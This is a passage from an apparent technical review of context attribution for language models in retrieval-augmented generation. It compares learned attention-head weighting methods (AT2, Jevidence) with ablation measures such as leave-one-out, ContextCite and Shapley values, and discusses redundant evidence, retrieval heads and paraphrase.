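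Pearson correlation does not depend on scale or offset. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* includes a short proof that maximizing it is equivalent to least squares after the best rescaling of the predictions. If $\rho$ is the correlation and the targets have variance 1, the remaining squared error is $1 - \rho^2$. But the loss rescales each answer separately, so an answer that barely depends on the context counts as much in training as one that depends on it completely. AT2's scores can rank the sources of one answer, but training does not require a given score to mean the same thing across answers, or all the scores to be small when the model answers from memory.

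For each version of AT2, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used 2,000 training examples and ran 32 random ablations on each, which took about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text). The sources in training were always individual tokens, and each ablation hid each token with probability 1/2. The fit took 1,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 examples, with one random sentence from each response as the target.

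### Why a single weight might be enough

The earlier approximation for one head's effect on the answer, $\frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\, g \cdot (v_i - o)$, suggests a reason why this could work. For small weights, the first factor is close to $a_i$. If one also replaces $g \cdot (v_i - o)$, which depends on the token's content, with its typical value for that head, $\theta_h$, and adds up the heads, the result is

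$$\Delta y_i \approx \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{i,h}$$

which is AT2's score for a single answer token. So AT2 should work to the extent that each head does much the same thing with whatever it attends to. A head that copies names and numbers into the answer probably meets this condition, because the tokens it attends to become more likely. A head whose effect varies from one token to the next doesn't meet it, and the fit should give it a small weight. (The derivation is rough, since it treats the heads as if none of them affected the others.)

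Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry illustrate the difference between heads with a passage about an American football game in which the kicker Neil Rackers scores field goals (kicks through the goalposts) from 27, 21 and 25 yards. Asked for his shortest, Phi-3.5-mini answers 21 yards and adds a sentence that lists all three distances. As it writes that sentence, head 4 of layer 19 puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25" in the passage, which also gives the lengths of several touchdown passes and runs. Head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 put high weights on parts of the passage that seem unrelated to the sentence, but average attention counts all three heads equally.

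They then looked at the weights AT2 had learned from a different dataset. The head with the largest weight attended to the relevant tokens in this passage, and the head with the weight nearest zero attended to unrelated ones. AT2's combined scores were highest for tokens related to the sentence, as were the scores from a surrogate model fitted to 256 ablations of this answer. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's match with the surrogate is better evidence than the apparent relevance of the highlighted tokens, because a token can be relevant to a sentence without having affected it.

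The location of the useful heads varies by model. In Phi-3.5-mini the large weights are mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, they are spread more evenly. A fixed rule such as averaging only the middle layers would therefore suit Phi-3.5-mini but not the other two, so each model needs its own training run.

### Results on question answering and summarization

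Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry evaluated AT2 on 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini generated the responses. They compared AT2 with three baselines: average attention, gradient size, and surrogates fitted to each answer separately by ContextCite's procedure, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. For each method, they measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), once with tokens as sources and once with sentences.

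AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient, and it performed about as well as the surrogates that used many ablations. This was also true for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. That result is central to the case for attention because it shows that attention weights are informative in Phi-3.5-mini once one knows which heads to use, even though average attention had failed on a close predecessor of that model in the ContextCite comparison.

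The sentence results are more impressive than the token results because the surrogate is harder to match. A context can contain thousands of tokens, and a surrogate with that many coefficients is noisy even with 256 ablations. With only a few dozen sentences, the same number of ablations should bring a surrogate close to the best that any additive score can do. The comparison did not include leave-one-out (LOO), so it is weaker evidence of how well AT2 predicts the effect of removing one source from an otherwise complete context.

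Similar averages can hide differences on single answers, as some of the paper's randomly chosen examples show. In one of them, Phi-3.5-mini summarizes an article about Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. AT2 and the 256-ablation surrogate each gave five sentences of the article more than a fifth of their top score, and three of the five were the same. Average attention picked out three sentences, only one of which was on the surrogate's list. In another example, the question is whether *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly magazines in 1998. The surrogate picked out eight sentences. AT2 gave high scores to more than twenty, most of them about other magazines. Part of the difference comes from the surrogate's LASSO penalty, since AT2 has nothing similar. Still, a user who wanted to know which sentences to check would have got little help from AT2 here. (Average attention did worse,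 with six sentences, none of them about either magazine.)

AT2 performed about as well when its weights came from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions and responses, as when they came from the dataset under test. This is partial evidence that weights calibrated on one set of questions carry over to another. The Dolly 15k examples used were summarization, question answering and information extraction, so the transfer was to new texts more than to new kinds of task. In a test on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B that included the model's own intermediate reasoning among the sources, AT2 again beat average attention and came close to the surrogates.

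### Cost, and a test on pruning

Once trained, AT2 scored HotpotQA responses from Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. A surrogate of similar quality needs at least 32 forward passes. The 64,000 passes used for training would be enough to run 32 ablations on each of 2,000 answers, or 256 on each of 250. A busy RAG service would soon save more compute than the training used, but someone who wants to examine a few dozen answers would do better to run the ablations. AT2 also needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell a model through an API rarely provide.

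Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used AT2 to improve answers to HotpotQA questions. Only two of the passages for each question are relevant, and models answer considerably better when they see just those two. For 4,000 questions, the researchers scored the passages, kept the top few, and had the model answer again. They graded the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Pruning with AT2 raised F1 more than pruning with average attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

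The pruning test measures how well a method finds passages that are useful for the question. This is closer to corroborative attribution, so the result isn't further evidence that AT2 predicts ablation effects. If an irrelevant passage misleads a model into a wrong answer, an accurate account of that answer's causes would rank that passage first, and pruning would keep it. AT2's lead over the surrogate suggests that weighted attention partly tracks relevance to the question, regardless of the model's answer.

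### The same method on images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the method to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that reason step by step about an image. The ablations mask attention to a region of the image. As in AT2, the method uses one weight per head, a Pearson loss, and 2,000 training examples with 32 masks each. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table gives the range of the four models' averages over five types of task. AttnLRP, which traces the output backwards through the network, needs more compute.

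| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Learned head weights | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 |

Random scores should have an LDS near zero, so something in the calculation probably raises the figures for every method, and the gaps between methods are more informative than the values themselves. Those gaps are large, and the top-5 drop is about three times as big with learned weights as with average attention. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network did not improve the results, which suggests that one weight per head already captures most of attention's predictive value here.

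Transfer was weaker than in AT2's tests on text. On one of the models, weights trained on a single type of task had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on that type and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. The lower scores were still well above those of average attention, and training on a mixture of tasks removed the difference between task types.

The training set contained only examples that the models had answered correctly. When the researchers compared predicted with actual effects at each step of the reasoning, the fit stayed stable in chains that ended in a right answer but deteriorated about a fifth of the way through chains that ended in a wrong one. This is a problem because people mostly look up sources when an answer seems wrong.

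### Masking as the standard of comparison

Both of these methods, however, ablate by masking, so they use attention weights to predict what happens when a mask sets those same weights to zero. AT2 might therefore predict the effect of changing attention better than the effect that a RAG user would want to know, that of removing a passage from the prompt. Researchers usually mask for practical reasons. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that deleting text changes the positions of the remaining tokens and requires tokenizing the text again.

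This worry is smaller than it appears, because masking differs from deletion only in the gaps it leaves in the position numbering, so only those gaps could favour AT2. The gaps are tiny in AT2's training, where hiding each token with probability 1/2 leaves, on average, one hidden token between neighbouring visible ones. They are longer in the sentence-level evaluation and can run to dozens of tokens or more.

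Cheng and colleagues trained AT2 with deletion instead, for models that choose from a list of options. Weighting the heads still helped. With one model, the top-ranked source was human-marked evidence on 55% of questions, compared with 16% when they added up the heads without weights. With another, the figures were 76% and 65%. Agreement with human-marked evidence doesn't establish how well AT2 predicts the effects of deletion. AT2 also trailed their own method, mainly because it read attention at only one position. But the results do show that head weights learned without masking are useful.

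Like ContextCite, AT2 has an advantage on the LDS because its training target resembles the test. (The top-5 drop is less similar to that target, since it removes five chosen sources and leaves the rest.) This advantage is fair when testing whether attention can predict ablation effects, because the test answers are new and AT2 has only one adjustable number per head. However, AT2 inherits any fault in ablation itself. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that the top-$k$ drop and the LDS are both based on removal, so a method can do well on them and still give misleading scores when the context repeats what the model learned in training.

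### Limits of a weighted sum

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry concede that attention weights capture only the first-order effects of ablation and miss interactions between tokens. AT2 uses the attention from one run on the full input, so if a sentence matters only when another sentence is missing, that attention may not reflect its importance. A surrogate fitted to the answer is also additive, but some of the runs used to fit it leave out the other sentence, so its coefficients include an average of the interaction.

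*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* similarly objects that fast approximations in general come with no guarantee of accuracy. Its method estimates all LOO effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations of the model, however long the context is. The guarantee requires that the output respond smoothly enough as tokens are gradually masked, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. The method is not yet a practical alternative to AT2.

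Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge a second limitation, which is that attention helps produce the whole probability distribution over the next token, not just the token the model picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. Removing the evidence for "dog" would make "cat" more likely, so that evidence has a negative ablation effect, but a head that attends to evidence for either answer would give it a positive score. AT2's weights can be negative, so it can produce negative scores, but to do so here it would need a head that attends mainly to evidence against the chosen answer. The same property might explain the pruning result. When the model's first answer is wrong, the runner-up may be right, and weighted attention would tend to keep the evidence for it.

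Learned weights don't account for indirect routes either, because AT2 counts only direct attention from the answer to the source. AT2 matched the surrogates anyway, so these routes probably matter little on the four datasets or carry information from the same sentences that the answer tokens attend to directly.

The method is harder to apply to newer models. Some recent Qwen models replace many of their attention layers with linear attention, which has no separate weight for each earlier token. Neither AT2 nor masking works in those layers because both need these weights, so Cheng and colleagues switched from masking to deletion. In Gemma 4 models, most heads can attend only to the preceding 1,024 tokens. When Cheng and colleagues fitted AT2 to all the heads of four Gemma-based models, it ranked human-marked evidence first on 28% to 43% of questions. When they used only the heads that can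 attend to the whole text, it did so on 42% to 64%.

The fit should have given the short-range heads almost no weight on its own. It probably failed because the training inputs were short enough for these heads to cover all of the text. The median training input had 197 tokens, while the median test input had 1,190. Training AT2 for a RAG system on contexts as long as the ones it will score should avoid this problem.

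## The case that ablation is an incomplete yardstick

AT2 inherits any fault in the ablation effects it learns from, and there is a fairly simple argument that ablation sometimes gives the wrong answer:

1. A source's score should tell us whether the model used that source to produce its answer.
2. An ablation effect tells us how much less probable the answer becomes when the source is missing.
3. If two sources each suffice for the answer, it stays about as probable when either one is missing.
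4. The model may still have used one of them, or both.

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that the model didn't use a source, and a high attention score for that source isn't necessarily wrong.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. Under Worledge and colleagues' counterfactual definition of contribution, when two passages are each sufficient for the answer, neither contributes on its own, so their near-zero ablation scores are correct. But this definition also implies that a model can take an answer straight from the context without any single source contributing to it, which would be little help to someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

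### Two passages with the same date

In a variant of the earlier example, a user asks when a bridge opened, and the report of the opening ceremony now gives the date too. With all four passages in the prompt, the answer has a probability of 0.92. The numbers are again invented, and the attention scores could come from a method such as AT2.

| Passage | Attention score | Probability without the passage | LOO log-probability drop |
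|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Town history | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 2. Notice with the date | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3. Opening ceremony, with the date | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 4. Another bridge | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Leave-one-out (LOO) ranks the town history first, although it doesn't contain the date. The two passages that contain the date get scores close to zero. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.04, a log-probability drop of 3.1.

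The rank correlation between attention and LOO is 0.4 here, so attention does badly if LOO is the standard. But attention does better than LOO on the top-2 drop. Attention ranks the notice and the ceremony highest, and removing them gives a drop of 3.1. LOO ranks the town history and the notice highest, and if removing them leaves a probability of 0.86, the drop is only 0.07. A method can therefore score well on the top-$k$ drop by finding redundant evidence, but only when $k$ is at least the number of copies. If six passages all gave the date, removing any five would make little difference.

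### How far random subsets repair the problem

ContextCite removes about half of the sources at a time, so some of its runs lack both passages with the date. Keep the other two passages in place and convert the four possible probabilities to logits: 2.44 with both passages, 2.31 with only the notice, 2.20 with only the ceremony report, and −3.18 with neither. Without the LASSO penalty, the surrogate's coefficient for a passage is its average effect with the other passage present and absent:

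$$w_{\text{notice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2.44 - 2.20) + (2.31 + 3.18)\right] \approx 2.87$$

The same calculation gives 2.75 for the ceremony report. The two coefficients add up to 5.62, the difference between having both passages and having neither. Each passage gets about half the credit, and both rank above the town history as long as its effect is small in every combination.

The repair gets weaker as the number of copies grows. Suppose that $m$ passages each suffice, and call the effect of removing all of them 1. A given copy makes a difference only in runs where all the others are missing. If each source is kept at random half the time, this happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$. Credit shrinks more slowly under the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It adds the sources to the prompt one at a time, records how much each one raises the answer's probability, and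 averages over every possible order. A copy gets credit only when it comes before all the other copies, which happens in $1/m$ of the orders. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives the leave-one-out and Shapley figures for redundant training examples, and the same algebra applies to passages.

| Number of copies | LOO score of each | ContextCite coefficient of each, no penalty | Shapley value of each |
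|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Sampling makes this worse. With five copies, only one random mask in 32 removes them all. If the experimenter runs 32 ablations, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five, and then the surrogate is fitted to data with no sign that the copies matter.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of the sources. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) computed them for questions with ten retrieved documents each, or 1,024 subsets. An average HotpotQA context has 42 sentences and therefore more than four trillion subsets, so the values have to be estimated from a sample. Nematov and colleagues also report that redundancy remains a significant difficulty for attribution by ablation, including Shapley values.

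Estimating Shapley values adds noise, which can cancel their advantage over LOO. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, trained a small network to score sets of sentences and ranked the sentences by either LOO or estimated Shapley values. LOO could be more effective on their benchmarks because it involves no sampling. They still prefer Shapley values because LOO gives no credit to a duplicated supporting sentence, and real retrievers don't reliably filter out duplicates. Their network isn't a language model, so the comparison is only suggestive for RAG.

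### How common redundant evidence is

This would matter little if retrieved passages rarely repeated each other. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, counted the repeats in two benchmarks of long documents with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions needed a fact that the document also stated outside the location the annotators had marked. The rate depended heavily on document type. In a larger pooled sample, it was 54% for financial reports, which give the same figures in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides.

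The other benchmark, MMDocRAG, is closer to RAG because it gives the model 15 candidate passages and images that a retriever selected as relevant. For 52% of its questions, at least two candidates each supplied the same required fact. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation, and two human reviewers checked a sample. The errors they found were mostly copies of a fact that Claude had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

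Yuan and colleagues then tested how hiding the evidence affects answers. They gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, six pages at a time and hid the marked location. When the fact appeared nowhere else, 11% to 33% of correct answers stayed correct. When the pages contained a copy, 76% to 94% did. In the copy group, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden, but not when every known copy was hidden too. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, on questions chosen because they had copies, but the effect is large in all four models.

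They also ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on one of the models. When a copy was present, the marked block received about a third of its score on questions without copies, and all the copies together received about as much as a single unrepeated block. This fits the arithmetic above fairly well. With copies, the best-placed marked block ranked 13th on average, compared with about third without them, so a user checking only the top five sources would often have missed it.

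One remedy is to find the copies and remove them as a group. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the marked location, search for other blocks that might state it, and check each one. Hiding all the blocks it accepted had 78% of the effect of hiding every annotated copy. Group removal tests whether the answer depends on the fact, which is usually what the user wants to know, but it can't determine which copy the model read. If two passages state the same date, the model could have taken it from the first, the second, or a mixture of the two, and removing either passage or both would give the same results in each case.

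Parametric memory acts like one more copy, and nobody can delete it from the prompt. Random subsets don't help with this copy because it is present in every run. *Cited but Unused* measured how well deletion separates claims that a model took from its context from claims that it took from memory. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so that 0.5 is chance. LOO reached 0.54 to 0.67 on six models. On one of them ContextCite reached 0.51, which is indistinguishable from guessing. (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studies the problem under controlled conditions, with facts that the model has or hasn't learned.)

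### Jevidence and human-marked evidence

The most detailed evidence that attention can succeed where LOO fails comes from Jevidence, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in November 2026. It is for models that choose among fixed answers and generate no text. The model reads a document, a question and a list of options, then gives a probability for each option in a single run. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary chat models restricted in this way and versions fine-tuned for the task.

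Because there are no answer tokens, there is no attention from the answer to average. Jevidence reads attention from the end of the prompt instead. Let $a_{t,h}(i)$ be the total attention that head $h$ puts on source $i$ from prompt position $t$, and let $T$ be the last position. The score of a source is

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{T,h}(i) + \sum_h \theta'_h\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{T-k,h}(i)$$

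Each head has one weight for the last position and another for the average of the $K$ positions before it, where $K$ is between 3 and 15 depending on the model. These weights form a linear probe, a simple model fitted to another model's internal values. Its training targets are the LOO effects of every source in 44,747 questions, and fitting maximizes the Pearson correlation between its scores and these effects within each question. Training uses no human annotation.

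The test, however, uses evidence marked by people. Cheng and colleagues took 3,279 questions from seven datasets. The documents include financial reports, contracts, clinical trials, government guidance and HotpotQA's Wikipedia passages. The median document has 36 sources, mostly sentences and table rows, and annotators marked 2.4 of them on average. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked source was one the annotators had marked, for two chat models from Google and Alibaba.

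| Method | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Attention from the last token, summed over heads | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| BM25 (keyword overlap with the question) | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| AT2 | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| LOO | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| ContextCite, 128 ablations | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Jevidence | 88.9% | 77.9% |

Jevidence beats LOO on both models, although it was trained only on LOO effects. In a wider comparison, it beat LOO on 20 of 24 models. Its lead over ContextCite is less consistent. Of the eight models on which Cheng and colleagues ran every method, Jevidence came first on six and ContextCite on two.

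ContextCite's lead over LOO is consistent with redundancy being part of the problem, since ablating random subsets partly corrects for it. But the number of ablations matters too. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored only 54.4% on Gemma-4-31B-it with 32 ablations, below LOO.

### Where the lead over LOO comes from

To explain how Jevidence could outperform its own training targets, Cheng and colleagues made two further runs for each question, one without any of the marked sources and one with nothing but the marked sources. They then sorted the questions into four groups, assigning each question to the first group that fitted:

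- Removing a single marked source lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
- No single marked source does this, but removing all of them together does.
- Removing all the marked sources changes little, yet they are enough to keep the answer when they are the only text left, and the answer changes if the whole document goes. Unmarked text must then contain the evidence as well.
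- All other questions, most of which the model can answer the same way without the document.

In the first group, Jevidence led LOO by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B-it, and by 4.6 points on Gemma-4-31B-it itself. In the other three groups it led by 20 to 30 points on the fine-tuned model and by 34 to 42 points on the original.

These gaps partly reflect how the questions were sorted. The last three groups contain only questions on which every marked source had a small LOO effect, so LOO was bound to do worse on them. The split still shows where attention and LOO disagree. When one marked source clearly matters, the two methods find marked evidence about equally often.

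The second group best supports the view that LOO is an incomplete standard. In that group, removing the marked sources together changes the answer's probability, so the answer depends on them, and Jevidence ranks one of them first much more often than LOO does. But removing them together is itself an ablation, so the result counts more against removing sources one at a time than against ablation in general.

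The fourth group supports this case less strongly. If the model would give the same answer without the document, the marked sentences may not have influenced that answer. A method that ranks them first has found relevant text, but LOO may be describing the model accurately when it doesn't rank them first.

### Wrong proposals in financial questions

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the ranking changes when only the wording of the question changes. They turned 550 questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset into yes-or-no questions about a proposed figure. Each question had three versions, which proposed the correct figure, a wrong figure obtained by using a neighbouring number from the report, or just the letter x. The document and the marked evidence stayed the same across the three versions.

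Jevidence ranked marked evidence first about as often in all three versions. LOO did much worse when the proposal was wrong or a placeholder, in some cases by 60% or more. Other ablation methods were generally more sensitive to changes in the proposal than attention methods were.

A likely reason is that "yes" and "no" depend on the report in different ways. A model needs the right row of the table to confirm a correct figure, so deleting the row should turn a "yes" into a "no". It doesn't need any row to reject the letter x as a percentage. A wrong figure is an intermediate case, since a model that can no longer find support for the figure will probably still reject it. LOO's result, that the marked row had little influence on the "no", may therefore be correct. Jevidence is clearly better for a user who wants to see the relevant part of the report whatever the model decided, but the test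 doesn't show that LOO misidentified the cause.

### The position from which attention is read

Much of Jevidence's advantage comes from where in the prompt it reads attention. Cheng and colleagues turned AT2 into Jevidence one change at a time and measured how often marked evidence ranked first, averaged over eight models. Training on the removal of single sources, using only heads in layers that can attend to the whole text, gave 63.1%. Reading attention from the positions just before the last one, instead of the last one, raised this to 83.5%. Reading from both sets of positions, with separate weights, gave 85.4%.

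The choice of which tokens' attention to use matters even more without any training. On Gemma-4-31B-it, summing the last token's attention over all these heads ranks marked evidence first on 16.6% of questions. Averaging this sum over the last four tokens raises the figure to 80.9%, slightly above ContextCite with 128 ablations.

Those last tokens are only formatting, such as the markers that open the model's turn. I suspect the model collects the evidence at these positions and the last token then reads it from there, which would be another case of the indirect routes that weaken raw attention. A RAG system that writes its answer has more positions to read from, so the choice of positions probably matters less. It could still matter for an answer of one or two words, because the model may have settled on the answer before it writes the first word.

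On Qwen3.6-27B, the same untrained sum puts marked evidence first on only 13.5% of questions. Many of this model's layers use linear attention, so Cheng and colleagues could read attention weights only from its full-attention layers. If the linear-attention layers carry much of the information from the document to the end of the prompt, those weights would not reflect it.

The type of layer may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B with the same kinds of layers, yet attention from its last token puts marked evidence first on 64.9% of questions, compared with 17.8% for the original model. Fine-tuning helped far less on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where the figure rose from 16.2% to 23.5%. Jevidence reaches 77.9% on Qwen3.6-27B from the full-attention layers alone, so those layers contain much of the information. Across the eight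 models, 43% to 47% of Jevidence's total absolute weight is negative, so it subtracts the attention of many heads, which an untrained sum can't do. The Qwen models also use different formatting tokens, so their last four positions may not have the same role as Gemma's.

Even with learned weights, the result can depend heavily on the choice of positions. On the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, Jevidence averages over the eight positions before the last and ranks marked evidence first on 69.3% of the FinQA questions. Averaging over seven positions would have raised this to 93.5%.

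### Relevance and cause

The main reply is that human-marked evidence is a corroborative standard. The annotators of these seven datasets marked what supports the correct answer, and their marks are the same for every model that Cheng and colleagues tested. A contributive score must be able to differ between two models that give the same answer for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that they want to find information relevant to the question, not information that influenced the model.

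BM25 shows that a method can identify relevant sources without measuring their influence on the model's answer. It compares the words of each source with the words of the question and never runs the model. Yet when Cheng and colleagues scored the whole ranking by AUROC, here the chance that a marked source ranks above an unmarked one, BM25 reached 78.2% and beat LOO on seven of the eight models. LOO was far better at picking the top-ranked source, but noise among the unimportant sources hurts it when the whole ranking counts. Locate, a tool from the company Perplexity that was trained directly to find relevant text, did about as well as Jevidence on Perplexity's own 27-billion-parameter model, putting marked evidence first on 90.9% of questions, compared with 91.3% for Jevidence.

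The same difficulty arises when a model answers incorrectly. Gemma-4-12B-it got 578 questions wrong, and Jevidence still ranked marked evidence first on 85.1% of them, compared with 89.9% when the model was right. If the model misread the marked sentence, that sentence caused the error. But if an irrelevant passage misled the model, the benchmark would count an attribution to that passage as a miss, even though it would be correct.

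So Jevidence's higher score than LOO does not establish that attention identifies causes better than ablation does. There is still reason to think the score reflects causes to some extent, because LOO effects were Jevidence's only training signal. Its weights are the same for every question, so they can't adapt to a question on which two passages happen to repeat each other. They have to favour heads that attend to sources whose removal usually matters. If those heads treat a fact the same way whether or not another passage repeats it, their attention would identify evidence that LOO misses. That assumption is reasonable, but removing one source at a time can't test it, because such removals have little effect on the questions where it matters.

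## Copied spans, paraphrases and summaries

Attention scores should agree with ablation effects better when an answer repeats its source word for word than when it paraphrases it, because some attention heads copy words from the context. Just before the model writes a word, such a head attends to the same word in the context and makes it more likely to come next. Ablating the source removes the word the head would copy.

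Copying heads also fit AT2's assumption that a head does much the same thing with whatever it attends to, so their attention weights should predict ablation effects well.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for copying heads in four model families. They hid one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other subjects and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a claim that the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

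By their definition, a head copies a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

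Switching off, or masking, the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were masked, models tended to give part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. When more were masked, models made up fluent but wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B answered questions about news articles too recent for it to have learned, and masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another.

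Wu and colleagues also examined mistakes that the models made with no heads masked. When a model extracted the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to that part. An attention score from these heads would then identify the text that misled the model, as a contributive method should. When a model made something up, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. That token usually isn't part of a retrieved passage, so in these cases the heads would add little to any passage's score.

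These experiments disabled heads, whereas ablation effects come from removing sources. Hiding the needle would presumably remove whatever these heads copy, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare attention weights with the effects of removing text. AT2 provides the closest link to ablation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry cite retrieval heads as one reason to give each head its own weight, and the AT2 head that attended to the field-goal distances as the model wrote them behaved much like a retrieval head.

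### Why rewording weakens the link

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that a copying score would miss. Qwen2-1.5B answers that a mosquito has two wings, but the source sentence mentions "a pair of wings" and doesn't contain the word "two". When Li and colleagues removed that sentence, the model's predictions changed most at the word "two", so ablation detected the dependence despite the rewording. But a head that attended to "pair" as the model generated "two" would have a retrieval score of zero for that word, even if it supplied the right information.

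A reworded fact may also come from several tokens at once. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.80 on one decisive token and the rest on tokens that contribute nothing. Hiding the decisive token cuts the head's useful output from 0.80 to 0. If the same meaning is instead spread across four tokens with a weight of 0.20 each, hiding one leaves 0.60 of useful weight out of a remaining total of 0.80. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 raises the 0.60 to 0.75, so the output barely changes. Hiding the whole sentence still reduces it to 0.

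Rewording should therefore make individual tokens look unimportant when they are ablated one at a time, but ablating a whole sentence or passage should still have most of its effect. This is less of a problem for RAG, where the sources are usually sentences or passages, than it would be for a map of highlighted words.

A head can supply the output word directly when the answer is a copy, but otherwise later layers have to turn what the head found into the word the model writes. Li and colleagues tracked this with the logit lens, a technique that treats a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one and reads off the most likely word. In the mosquito example, several correct words appeared in Chinese in the upper layers before they appeared in English, and the feed-forward part of the last few layers (the part that processes each position separately) made "two" and "wings" much more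 likely. So even for whole passages, how much an attention weight matters depends on processing that the weight doesn't capture.

### Heads selected by the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that the copying score may miss heads that work by meaning, including those involved in paraphrase. Their alternative never looks at the answer. It measures how much attention a head puts on the relevant documents $D^*$ from the tokens of the question $q$:

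$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \; \sum_{t \in q} \; \sum_{i \in d} a^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

They averaged this score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and kept the heads with the highest averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share one on average. Masking their 32 heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking the top 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline.

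The second result is surprising because the needle test is a copying task and the copying heads were identified using that test. One possible explanation is that other heads locate the needle while the model processes the question, and the copying heads depend on that step to attend to the right place when the model answers. This would be another indirect route that AT2 doesn't count.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked passages using the attention heads they had chosen. With Llama-3.1-70B, the top ten passages included 88.3% of the relevant ones on LongMemEval, compared with 58.2% for a similar method that uses all heads. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91.8% and 85.3%. These results support choosing heads carefully, but they measure relevance to the question, so they don't show that the chosen heads predict ablation effects on reworded answers.

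The comparison doesn't isolate paraphrase either, because the two scores differ in which tokens the attention comes from, whether the attended token has to match the output, and what data was used to choose the heads. Zhang and colleagues found that both their scoring rule and their more natural data helped, but the scoring rule combines the first two changes. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), on optimizing retrieval heads for long contexts, still identifies these heads by how often they copy.

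AT2 doesn't have this weakness, because it gives weight to any head whose attention predicts the effects of ablation, whether or not the answer repeats the source's words. Heads that respond to meaning should get large weights if they behave consistently enough. But training AT2 mostly on copied answers would favour copying heads and might make it do worse on paraphrases.

### Attention and leave-one-out on copied spans

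The most direct comparison on near-verbatim answers comes from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. They wanted to find the evidence for any part of an answer, down to a single word. Their method has four steps:

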